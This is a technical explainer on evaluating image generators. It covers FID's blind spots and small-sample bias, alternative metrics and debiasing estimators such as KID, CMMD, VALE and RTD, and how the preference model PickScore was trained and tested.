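*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect in StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator whose truncation setting trades variety for typical-looking results. Tightening the setting from 1.0 to 0.5 raised FID against the generator's own unrestricted output from 5.97 to 57.89. Precision, the share of images that resemble something in the reference set, rose from 0.817 to 0.963. Recall, the share of the reference set that the images cover, fell from 0.750 to 0.221. Someone checking the faces one by one would probably have preferred those made at 0.5, despite their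 worse FID.

FID is also good at detecting missing categories. When Chen removed two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, FID detected the change in 93 percent of trials with only 200 images per set, more often than any other method in the comparison. But when Chen moved every embedding 5 percent closer to the average, FID detected the change in only 8 percent of trials, barely above the 5 percent expected from false alarms, while Chen's test, ZID, detected it in 97 percent.

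You can't tell from a high FID whether a set of images has too little variety or too much scatter. Chen ran an image model called DiT-XL/2 at guidance scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and FID was lowest at 2 and rose in both directions. At a scale of 1, many images resembled no real picture. At 8, most images looked realistic, but recall had dropped as low as 0.025.

### What the formula leaves out

FID does not measure whether images match their prompts, because its formula never pairs the two. If a model's pictures for "cat" and "boat" prompts were swapped, its FID would not change. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (2021) proposes a variant that includes the input.

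FID is equally unhelpful about individual failures. One grotesque picture among 50,000 moves the average by only a fifty-thousandth of its distance from it.

The formula also misses any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. In the one-number example, a generator could give half its images the value 3 and the other half the value 7. These match the real images' mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2, so FID is 0, although no generated image is near 5, where the real ones are most common. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) tests a two-dimensional version, in which a bell-shaped cloud of points splits into four clusters that move steadily apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed. The Fréchet formula returned 0 at every stage.

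Chen produced the same failure with pixels. The program started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings were close to those of real photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs held back for comparison. Both values are high because small sets inflate FID. An ordinary generator would be very unlikely to make such images by accident, but the risk is greater when developers train a generator directly to lower its FID.

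The formula gives the exact Fréchet distance between normal distributions, but *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) noted that real embeddings are not normal. Jayasumana and colleagues later applied three statistical tests to the embeddings of the 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected normality with p-values of virtually zero. With that many images, such tests reject normality even when the departure from it is slight. But a two-dimensional map of the embeddings also showed several separate clusters, as one would expect from a network trained to separate 1,000 classes. For such data, the formula gives only a lower bound on the true distance. A large FID from enough images therefore reflects a difference between the embeddings, but a small one is weak evidence that the sets are alike.

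### Features made for ImageNet classes

Inception-v3 was trained to tell the ImageNet classes apart, so its features can leave out anything that doesn't help with that. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. To see what FID responds to in portraits, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one generated face at a time to a set of 49,999 others and traced which parts of the picture most influenced the score. These parts were usually outside the face. They matched the object to which Inception-v3 gave the highest probability, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

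The team then tested how far FID could fall without better pictures. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, used an optimiser to give each one a weight that would lower FID, and drew 50,000 faces according to those weights, without changing the generator. FID fell by 66 percent, from 5.30 to 1.78, and by 72 percent in the same experiment on pictures of places. Large grids of the images showed no clear improvement. Faces with high and low weights both included realistic and visibly flawed pictures, in about equal proportions. When the researchers recomputed the distance with CLIP embeddings, it fell by only 4 percent for faces and 11 percent for places.

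A similar effect can arise by accident, without deliberate selection of images. Projected FastGAN is a generator whose training uses a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at settings where the two had similar FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP-based distance was significantly worse. The pre-trained network had probably led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details that improve FID.

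### Comparisons with human judgment

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with human judgments on a much larger scale. The study generated images with 41 models trained on four datasets and collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants. In each trial, a participant saw one image and decided whether it was real or generated. A model's human error rate is the share of images that people misjudged, so a higher rate means more realistic images.

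On three of the four datasets, people mistook images from diffusion models for real ones significantly more often than images from any other type of model. Yet FID often gave better scores to GANs, an older type of generator that includes StyleGAN2. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception embeddings correlated strongly with the human error rate. The Pick-a-Pic study, which collected people's choices between generated images, found a negative correlation between FID and human rankings of text-to-image models.

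Lack of variety doesn't explain why FID rates the diffusion models worse than people do. It was a plausible explanation because people judging single images can't notice when a model's pictures are realistic but repetitive. Stein and colleagues tested it on ImageNet by measuring the variety within each class. GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the variety of the training data less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID.

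The team also recomputed the Fréchet distance with embeddings from other networks. Using DINOv2, which Meta trained on a large set of unlabeled images, largely removed the conflict with human ratings. Its embeddings usually reflected the layout of the whole picture as well as the main object, whereas Inception-v3 tended to respond to a single object. For any given network, the Fréchet distance and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which does not assume normality, ranked the models almost identically, so the choice of network mattered far more in this study than the choice of formula. The models were not text-to-image systems, so the result may not carry over fully to images made from varied prompts.

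Jayasumana and colleagues did study text-to-image models, and they changed both the network and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP embeddings and a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. For two embeddings x and y, the program computes a similarity

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²), with σ = 10,

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. CMMD is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image, all multiplied by 1,000. If the two sets have the same distribution, the three averages cancel out. This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions.

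The researchers had human raters compare images from the full version of Muse, a Google model that refines each picture in steps, with images from a version that stopped refining early. Three raters judged each pair, for 1,633 prompts.

| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by most raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
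| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The team already knew that FID favoured every early-stopped version, so this one comparison shows that FID can be badly wrong, but not how often. FID was also wrong in a second experiment. Muse uses a decoder to rebuild images from compressed codes, and the researchers randomly replaced each code with a probability of 20 percent. The images became visibly worse and CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

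KID uses Inception embeddings without assuming that they are normally distributed, and its row shows the same mistake as FID's. The weak point in this test was therefore probably the Inception features, as in the study by Stein and colleagues, rather than the normality assumption.

### What a new network leaves unsolved

Changing the network reduces the bias toward ImageNet classes, but the score still ignores the prompt, and a Fréchet distance still reduces each set to its mean and covariance. Chen demonstrated this second limitation with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. On this metric, where lower is better, points drawn from a Gaussian fitted to real CIFAR-10 embeddings scored 33.9, while embeddings of other real photographs scored 76.5.

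A model that only copied its training images could also do very well on any of these distances, so Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly. They found that the DINOv2-based distance gives more weight to realism than to variety. With strong guidance, DiT's images were much less varied within each class, but the model still scored very well.

CMMD uses CLIP embeddings, so it shares CLIP's limits. Stein and colleagues found that these embeddings depend mostly on a few main objects, perhaps because captions rarely describe texture or fine detail. *M3-Score* points out that CLIP learned from natural images, which makes it a doubtful choice for X-rays and other medical scans.

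### The choice of reference set

FID also depends on which real pictures serve as the standard. Lee and Kim's *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (October 2026) examined this dependence by splitting the distance into parts. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the moves that turn one bell curve into the other. Each move has a component along any chosen direction in the embedding space, and the average squared component is that direction's share of the distance. The shares for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to FID.

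They applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 sampling steps and COCO as the reference. FID was 14.6, and a single direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24 percent of it. The next two accounted for 3.8 and 2.5 percent. To interpret the main direction, the researchers compared it with 24 photographic concepts, each defined by groups of COCO images that CLIP placed at opposite ends of a scale. The best match was simplicity of composition, which ranges from cluttered scenes to a single clear subject. The generated images were simpler on average than COCO's photographs.

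This helps explain why FID against COCO rises (gets worse) when the model takes more sampling steps, even though the images score higher on the preference metric ImageReward. About two thirds of the increase in FID between 15 and 50 steps lay along the main direction. That direction's name is only approximate, though. Lee and Kim also built a direction for simplicity of composition independently of FID, and it accounted for about two fifths of the increase.

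The researchers repeated the test with five more reference sets. More steps shifted the average generated image in a broadly similar direction each time, but FID got worse against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, improved against two collections of face portraits, and hardly changed against MJHQ, a set chosen for its visual appeal. The prompts changed along with the reference sets, so the references may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, a rise in FID can simply mean that a model has moved away from cluttered everyday photographs, which many users would not regard as a fault. Switching to DINOv2 embeddings does not remove this problem, since the largest share of the distance from COCO, 14 percent, again lay along a direction that best matched simplicity of composition.

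### Fixed protocols and the case for keeping FID

Technical details can change FID as much as a better model would. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed FID for one StyleGAN2 face generator using two versions of Inception-v3 from popular software packages, and got 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. Computing FID also requires resizing every picture to 299 by 299 pixels, and the resizing functions in common packages can introduce jagged artefacts. According to Lee and Kim, resizing differences alone can shift FID by several points on identical images.

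These problems don't affect a comparison when both models are evaluated with the same reference images, network file, resizing method and number of images. FID is then reproducible, and it measures coverage of the reference set. It also has a longer published record than any of its replacements, so recent papers often add newer metrics without dropping it. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), which proposes a faster sampling method, reports FID alongside CMMD, a CLIP-based score and ImageReward.

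Despite their criticisms, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for following a training run and say that very large values indicate failed training quite reliably. They add that when simple changes of settings improve FID, the pictures generally do get better. This view is informed opinion more than measurement, since it rests partly on conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generative models. The results from Muse and from Stable Diffusion's sampling steps are exceptions, because in both cases a change of settings improved the images but worsened FID. The team's main warning concerns comparisons between models with different designs or training methods, where one model may happen to reproduce ImageNet-like details better. For those comparisons, they recommend confirming any improvement with a Fréchet distance based on a network that was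 not trained on ImageNet.

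## Why FID misleads on small samples

Using the same number of images for each model makes an FID comparison repeatable, but the scores can still be wrong. The formula is defined with the true mean and covariance of each source, which could be known exactly only from unlimited images. In practice, researchers substitute the mean and covariance of the images they have. This plug-in estimator is too high on average, and its bias, the gap between its average value and the true FID, grows as the number of images falls.

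The effect appears even when both sets contain real images. The training and test images of CIFAR-10 come from the same collection, so the true distance between them should be close to 0. When *Demystifying MMD GANs* compared 10,000 images from each, FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) split a collection of real tissue images into two halves of 25,000 and got an FID of 8.5. The images were tiles cut from about 2,100 microscope slides, and tiles from the same slide resemble each other, which probably raised the FID.

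### How sampling noise turns into distance

The easiest case to work out is a perfect generator, whose true FID is 0. Suppose that real and generated embeddings both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so each embedding consists of d uncorrelated numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator knows the real mean and covariance exactly and estimates the generator's from n images.

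Error in the sample mean adds a little to the estimate. The squared difference between each of the mean's d entries and the true value of 0 averages 1/n, so together they add d/n on average.

The covariance adds much more. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its main directions, and here the true ones all equal 1. If the sample covariance has eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_d, this part of the formula becomes

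Σ_i (√λ_i − 1)²,

where √λ_i is the measured standard deviation in one direction. A value of 1.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, and so does a value of 0.9. Errors in opposite directions therefore accumulate instead of cancelling. They are also larger than one might expect. With 2,048 dimensions and 50,000 images, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.64 to 1.45, although every true eigenvalue is 1.

The average of this sum follows from two facts. When λ is near 1, (√λ − 1)² is close to (λ − 1)²/4. And the sum of all the (λ_i − 1)² equals the sum of the squared errors in every entry of the covariance matrix. That squared error averages about 2/n for each of the d entries on the diagonal and 1/n for each of the d² − d others, so the total is (d² + d)/n. Taking a quarter of this, dropping the smaller term and adding the contribution of the mean gives

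expected FID estimate ≈ d²/(4n) + d/n.

With d = 2,048 features and n = 50,000 images, a perfect generator would have an FID of about 21. Nearly all of that comes from pairs of features that happen to be slightly correlated in the sample. Each pair adds only about 0.00001, but there are 2.1 million pairs.

The figure of 21 is only an illustration, because Inception features have a different scale. If every embedding were ten times smaller, FID and its bias would be a hundred times smaller. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured the real effect on seven image generators trained on ImageNet, using corrected estimates from 300,000 images per generator as the reference. The plug-in estimator's average error was 0.63 with 50,000 images and 3.59 with 10,000, about a thirtieth of what the standard Gaussian case gives.

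The approximation also becomes less accurate as n approaches d, because some sample eigenvalues then fall close to 0, where (λ − 1)²/4 is much too small. At n = 5,000, the approximation gives 210, while the expected FID estimate is about 223. At n = 2,048, it gives 513, while the expected estimate is about 620.

### Fewer images than dimensions

Two points lie on a line, and three points lie in a plane. In the same way, n images can vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean. With 2,048 images or fewer, the sample variance is therefore 0 in at least one of the 2,048 directions, which makes the covariance matrix singular. With 1,000 images, it is 0 in at least 1,049 directions.

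The software still returns a score because the Fréchet formula doesn't require inverting the matrix. But the formula treats every empty direction as one in which the generator's images don't vary. In the standard Gaussian case, each such direction adds 1 to FID, so even a perfect generator would score above 1,049 with 1,000 images. Real features vary very little in many directions, so the penalty is far smaller, but it still helps explain why 512 real photographs scored 58.6 in the *What FID Hides* experiment described earlier.

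### Why equal sample sizes are not enough

At a given sample size, FID's bias differs between models. This is more serious than a bias shared by every model, because it can put the models in the wrong order. Other things being equal, a generator with more variety has larger sampling errors and so a larger bias.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* shows how this can reverse a ranking, using an example with one number per image. Let the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.9, while model B matches the real distribution exactly. Their true FIDs are 0.01 and 0. If the evaluator knows the real distribution exactly but has only ten images from each model, the expected estimates are about 0.140 for A and 0.155 for B. The worse model has the lower expected FID because its narrower spread produces less sampling noise. The paper sets A's standard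 deviation at 1 − 1/m for a sample of m images, so a similar pair exists at every sample size.

The same paper gives an example with 2,048 dimensions, closer to FID's ordinary use, in which estimates from 50,000 images per model reliably rank the models in the wrong order. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the mistake, because the estimates vary little from one sample to the next. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 5,000 dimensions and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5, but the plug-in estimate averaged 37.86 over 50 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.014.

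Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found the effect in trained image generators. They showed that the expected score from N images is roughly

FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N,

where FID_∞ is the score with unlimited images and K depends on the generator. The team plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Those generators had learned from different datasets, which could account for some of the difference. A second comparison avoided this problem by using two GANs with the same architecture, trained separately. At one sample size the first had the better FID, at another they tied, and at a third the second was ahead.

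Chong and Forsyth conclude that nobody should compare generators by FID at a fixed number of images. The later ImageNet measurements suggest that this rule is too strict when the gap between scores is large. With 50,000 images, the plug-in estimator's error averaged 0.63 and varied little among the seven generators, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.13. For generators like these, unequal bias would probably reverse the order only if the true scores were close, as they often are in published comparisons. For example, at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, the corrected scores of the generators StyleGAN-XL and VAR-d36 were 1.75 and 1.96.

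The part of the bias that the generators share also matters when someone reads FID as a measure of quality. The best of the three generators at that resolution had a corrected FID of 0.64, and an ordinary estimate from 50,000 images would be roughly twice that.

### Extrapolating to unlimited images

A different calculation can reduce the bias, but *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. The obstacle is the square root in the formula. If a generator draws a share α of its images from one source and the rest from another, the average result of any estimator that uses n images is a polynomial in α, because each way of dividing the images between the sources contributes a power of α times a power of 1 − α. The true FID contains the square root of a variance that changes with α, and this root is generally not a polynomial, so no estimator can have the right average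 for every α. Chong and Forsyth point out that an estimator's bias can still be very small.

Their method, FID-infinity, uses the straight-line relationship between FID and 1/N, where N is the number of images. It generates 50,000 images and computes FID on 15 random subsets, with sizes evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000. It then fits a line to the scores as a function of 1/N and takes the value where 1/N is 0 as its estimate. In a test, the researchers used 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000, and the predictions were close to the scores they computed directly.

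A simpler version needs only two scores. The program divides N images into groups of N/3 and 2N/3 and calculates

2 × (estimate from 2N/3 images) − (estimate from N/3 images).

Suppose N is 30,000, the true FID is 10 and K is 30,000. The expected score is 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 for the group of 20,000 images and 10 + 3 = 13 for the group of 10,000. The calculation gives 2 × 11.5 − 13 = 10, the true FID. It works for any K because the smaller group has twice the bias of the larger one.

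The cancellation is exact only if the bias is exactly K/N, but the bias also has smaller terms in 1/N², 1/N³ and so on. If the next term adds 0.25 to the first score and 1 to the second, the result is 2 × 11.75 − 14 = 9.5, which is too low. The leftover error can be large when the smallest subset has few images relative to the number of dimensions. In the simulation with a true distance of 5, where the smallest subsets had 5,000 samples in 5,000 dimensions, FID-infinity averaged −9.13, although a distance cannot be negative.

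Extrapolation also amplifies random noise. If the variance of an estimate is proportional to one over the number of images, the two-group version has nine times the variance of a single estimate from all N images. Chen and colleagues calculate that reusing one pool for all 15 subsets raises the main part of the variance by only about a third.

Chong and Forsyth reduce the noise further by choosing the generator's random inputs from a Sobol sequence, which spaces them more evenly than ordinary random numbers. For one GAN, this lowered the standard deviation of FID at 50,000 images from 0.058 to 0.044. The technique requires control over these inputs, which commercial image services usually don't offer.

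### The estimators of October 2026

Chen and colleagues developed two further corrections. The first, variance-aware linear extrapolation (VALE), extends FID-infinity by fitting a curve instead of a line to cancel the 1/N² term and, optionally, later ones. It also gives more weight to scores from larger subsets because they are less noisy.

The second, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), avoids the main source of the bias, which is that a random error multiplied by itself is always positive. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 3 and each measurement is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The squares of the measurements average 10, although the true square is 9. The products of two independent measurements, however, average exactly 9. RTD applies this idea to the covariance. It makes a rough estimate from some of the images and writes the correction as a series of products. It then computes each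 factor in a product from a separate group of the remaining images. The series is infinite, so the program stops once the remainder is negligible.

The team proved how the error of each method depends on the number of dimensions d and the number of images n. The table omits constant factors. For large d, the last column shows how many times more images a method needs to keep the same error when d doubles.

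| Method | Error with n images | Increase in images when d doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimator | √(d/n) + d²/n | 4 times |
| FID-infinity | √(d/n) + d³/n² | 2.8 times |
| VALE, second order | √(d/n) + d⁴/n³ | 2.5 times |
| RTD | √(d/n) | 2 times |

The √(d/n) term is random noise, and Chen and colleagues proved that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The other terms are leftover bias. These results assume that the features are Gaussian, which real Inception features are not, and that the evaluator knows the mean and covariance of the real images exactly. The second assumption is reasonable for a huge reference set, but with 30,000 COCO photographs, the result is best read as the distance to those particular photographs.

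The proofs don't cover real features, so the ImageNet experiment is an important check. The next table gives each method's average error across the seven generators.

| Generated images | Plug-in | FID-infinity | VALE, second order | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

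RTD was the most accurate with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000. It used 60 percent of the images for a rough first estimate of a covariance with 2,048 dimensions. With 10,000 images, that left only 6,000 for the first estimate, probably too few for the series to converge. Second-order VALE did about as well with 10,000 images as FID-infinity did with 50,000. The researchers recommend RTD at 50,000 images and second-order VALE when images are scarce.

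The standard for this table was RTD's own estimate from 300,000 images, which could have favoured RTD. However, RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 images when the team used FID-infinity or the plug-in estimator as the standard. VALE may do slightly worse on a new model, because the team chose its settings using other images from the same seven generators. All the methods took two seconds or less per estimate on the researchers' hardware, so generating the images still takes most of the time.

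Replacing Inception with another network does not remove the bias. With 50,000 images, the plug-in estimator's average error was 0.63 for Inception embeddings, 0.23 for CLIP and 6.94 for DINOv2. DINOv2's error was the largest even though its embeddings have half as many dimensions as Inception's, because the error also depends on the scale of the embeddings. When Bhat and colleagues repeated their split-half test with six networks, the distances between the two real halves ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 and did not follow the number of dimensions.

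### KID, a distance with an unbiased estimator

*Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed replacing the Fréchet formula with one that a sample can estimate without bias. The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, starts with the same Inception embeddings and computes a similarity for each pair of images,

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³,

where d is 2,048. With m real images x and n generated images y, the estimate is

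KID = average of k(x_i, x_j) over pairs of different real images
+ average of k(y_i, y_j) over pairs of different generated images
− 2 × average of k(x_i, y_j) over all real-generated pairs.

Each average has the right expected value at any sample size because no image is paired with itself, so, as in RTD, no random error gets multiplied by itself. When the true distance is 0, some estimates must fall below 0 to balance those above it, so a slightly negative KID is not a software error. In the comparison of CIFAR-10's training and test images, KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images, while FID was still well above the 8.1 it reached with 10,000.

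The cubic similarity makes KID sensitive to the mean, the covariance and the skewness, which describes how lopsided a distribution is. Two sets that match on all three would have a KID of 0, even if their distributions differ in other ways. KID also misses differences that Inception features don't capture, as in the Muse experiment described earlier.

Computation grows with the square of the number of images, because every image is paired with every other. For large samples, *Demystifying MMD GANs* recommends averaging the results from many small subsets. Its experiments used 100 subsets of 1,000 images each, drawn from larger pools.

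An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value on a single sample. Chong and Forsyth suggest that KID's relatively high variance kept it from becoming as popular as FID. In one comparison of two generators of bedroom pictures, KID was 0.028 for the first and 0.032 for the second, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001. Their FIDs were 31.95 and 35.28, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. FID seems to separate the two far more clearly, but its standard deviations don't measure its bias. KID and FID are also on different scales, and no formula converts one into the other.

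### A medical study with very small groups

Small samples are sometimes unavoidable because real images are scarce. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) examined whether chest X-ray generators work equally well for patients of every age, sex and race. This required a separate distance for each combination, such as Asian women aged 60 to 80. The rarest combinations had only 47 to 92 images in the training data. The team's main distance applied the Fréchet formula to features from a network trained on medical scans.

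Small numbers of real and synthetic images can inflate this distance, so the researchers repeated the comparisons with two other methods. When they corrected the distance for its estimated bias, the winning generator stayed the same in 41 of the 42 groups they checked. When they used KID with the same medical features, it stayed the same in 38 of 42. They excluded the four smallest groups they had withheld from training, each with fewer than 120 images.

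Bias therefore determined the winner in few of this study's comparisons between generators, probably because the generators had similar biases within each group. The four changes under KID are harder to interpret because KID responds to somewhat different properties of the images and is noisy in small groups, so either metric could be wrong.

Comparing FID between patient groups is riskier than comparing generators within one group. A rare group has fewer real images, so its FID will tend to be higher even if the generator depicts that group just as well. An apparent unfairness could therefore come partly from the sample sizes. Evaluators can reduce this effect by using equally large samples from every group, though the biases may still differ.

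### What each sample size can support

With 100 images, FID is almost useless for measuring the size of the distance, since the sample can vary in at most 99 of 2,048 directions. KID is unbiased at this size but probably too noisy for anything except very large differences. A small sample can still help show whether two sets differ at all, if the evaluator compares the score with the scores of many random sets of real images of the same size. *What FID Hides* used this method with FID to detect two missing classes with only 200 images per set.

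At 1,000 images, the covariance matrix is still singular, and the FID is not comparable with published values computed from 50,000. KID, reported with its variation across repeated samples, is the better choice. KID is often averaged over subsets of 1,000 images, but those subsets usually come from a much larger pool, so this practice does not show that 1,000 images are enough.

At 5,000 images, the covariance can have full rank, but the bias is still large. If the ImageNet errors kept growing in proportion to 1/n, the plug-in score would be at least 7 points too high. With this many images, FID can track a single model through training if the number of images stays fixed, and it can detect a failure that shifts the score by tens of points, but it can't show which of two good models is better. FID-infinity doesn't help either, because 5,000 images is the smallest subset in its standard procedure.

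With 10,000 images, the choice of estimator matters most. In the ImageNet experiment, the plain FID score was 3.6 points too high on average, while second-order VALE was off by 0.14. A one-point difference between the corrected scores of two similar models is probably real, but a difference of 0.1 could easily be noise. RTD is unsuitable at this sample size.

At 50,000 images, plain FID is adequate for separating models whose scores differ by a point or more, if both are scored with the same reference images and software. For differences of a few tenths, it is safer to use RTD or second-order VALE and to measure the remaining noise with several independent samples. Using 50,000 images is a convention that doesn't guarantee the correct order, since *Demystifying MMD GANs* produced a wrong one at this size. It also helps to score held-out real images in the same way. If they score 2 and a generator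 scores 2.3, most of the generator's score may be sampling error.

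## PickScore and other scores learned from human preferences

A preference model learns which generated images people like from human choices between images made from the same prompt. PickScore, released in 2023, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on more than half a million such choices. The networks behind CLIPScore and FID did not learn these preferences, because CLIPScore's network learned from web captions and FID's learned ImageNet classes.

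### How Pick-a-Pic gathered its choices

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users could type any prompt and see two images made from it. The user picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. In a pilot, the team tried showing four images at once and leaving out the tie option. Users were more engaged, and raters agreed more, when the app showed two images and allowed ties.

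The researchers found their users through Reddit, Twitter and other social media instead of hiring annotators. They reasoned that people who want a picture write more creative prompts and know what they meant. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned anyone who judged unreasonably fast. PickScore's training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. One prompt reads "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city", while a typical COCO caption reads "A woman wearing a net on her head cutting a cake".

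The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL, at various guidance scales. PickScore's training data therefore includes no images from generators newer than early 2023.

### From choices to a score

For a prompt x and an image y, PickScore is

s(x, y) = T × (E_txt(x) · E_img(y)),

where E_txt and E_img are CLIP's text and image encoders and T is a scale factor learned in training. The code in *Model Card for PickScore v1* first scales both embeddings to length 1, so the score is a cosine similarity multiplied by T. Apart from the constant, this is nearly the same formula as CLIPScore's. The main difference is in the encoders, which Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned from CLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP.

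If two images for the same prompt score s_1 and s_2, the predicted probability that a user prefers the first is the softmax

p̂_1 = exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)).

The predicted chance that an image wins a comparison depends only on the difference between the two images' scores. An image that leads by 1 point has a 73 percent chance of winning, since 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. A lead of 0.5 points gives 62 percent, and a lead of 0.25 gives 56 percent. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model that leaderboards use, and one PickScore point equals about 174 Elo points.

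Training adjusts the encoders so that these predictions fit the users' choices. The target (p_1, p_2) is (1, 0) if the user chose the first image, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The loss is

L = p_1 (log p_1 − log p̂_1) + p_2 (log p_2 − log p̂_2),

where a term with p = 0 counts as 0. Suppose the first image leads by 1 point. The loss is 0.31 if the user chose it, 1.31 if the user chose the other and 0.12 if the user called a tie. A tie costs nothing only when the two scores are equal.

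The team gave less weight to examples whose prompts appeared often, so that a few prompts would not dominate training. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, slightly less than one pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

Kirstain and colleagues also tried a loss closer to CLIP's original, one that contrasted each image with images made for other prompts in the batch. They expected it to preserve more of CLIP's general abilities, but it predicted users' choices less accurately than the version they released (65.2 percent against 70.5 percent). The released version was trained only on comparisons between two images made for the same prompt, so it learned to penalise a mismatch with the text only as much as users did when choosing.

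### Reading a PickScore

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives an idea of typical values. Images from its base model had a mean PickScore of 23.06, which rose to 23.31 after the model was trained on a different score. The released PickScore has a scale factor T of about 100, so these means correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.231 and 0.233.

Some papers report the cosine similarity without scaling it, so the same image may appear as 23.1 in one table and 0.231 in another. A reader who confuses the two units will badly misjudge a result. A lead of 0.01 is negligible on the scaled version, but in cosine similarity it equals a full scaled point, or a predicted win rate of 73 percent.

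The 0.25-point gap in that study is statistically clear (interval 0.21 to 0.30) but small. When two images differ by 0.25 points, the formula gives the higher-scoring one only a 56 percent chance of winning. The average gap alone doesn't determine the win rate between the two models, because the gap varies by prompt.

PickScores for different prompts are not comparable. Adding 5 points to the score of every image made for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not give prompts a common zero point. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 Pick-a-Pic prompts with several image models. The prompt affected the range of scores more than the choice of model did. If two papers used different prompts, readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the models by comparing their mean PickScores.

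### The 2023 tests

The first test measured how well PickScore predicted users' choices on 500 prompts kept out of training, each from a different user. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if either the prediction or the answer, but not both, was a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8 percent. PickScore scored 70.5, an earlier preference model called HPS 66.7, ImageReward 61.1 and unmodified CLIP-H 60.8.

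Human experts scored 68.0, which led Kirstain and colleagues to call PickScore's performance superhuman. The experts were the team's friends and colleagues, who saw the prompt but did not know what its writer had in mind. PickScore therefore predicted a stranger's choice at least as well as another person could. With 500 examples, each figure has a margin of error of up to four points, so even the 2.5-point lead over the experts could be due to chance.

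A second test compared rankings of models. The team took about 14,000 choices on the held-out prompts, covering 45 configurations (four generators at different guidance scales), and calculated Elo ratings from them. They then recalculated the ratings using each metric's predictions in place of the users' choices. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, they repeated this 50 times with the votes shuffled. PickScore's ratings had an average correlation of 0.790 with those from real users, compared with 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H.

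Both tests favour PickScore because, although the prompts were new to it, the choices came from the same app and generators as its training data, and probably from some of the same users. ImageReward and HPS were trained on other people's choices between other images. Kirstain and colleagues give this difference as one possible reason for their model's lead, along with its larger dataset.

*ImageReward* reports a separate test in which each metric selected the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. People preferred the selected image to an ordinary one 73.3 percent of the time when ImageReward chose it, 72.2 percent when PickScore did and 67.2 percent when HPS did. Each team's model won its own test, but ImageReward beat PickScore by only 1.1 percentage points in this one.

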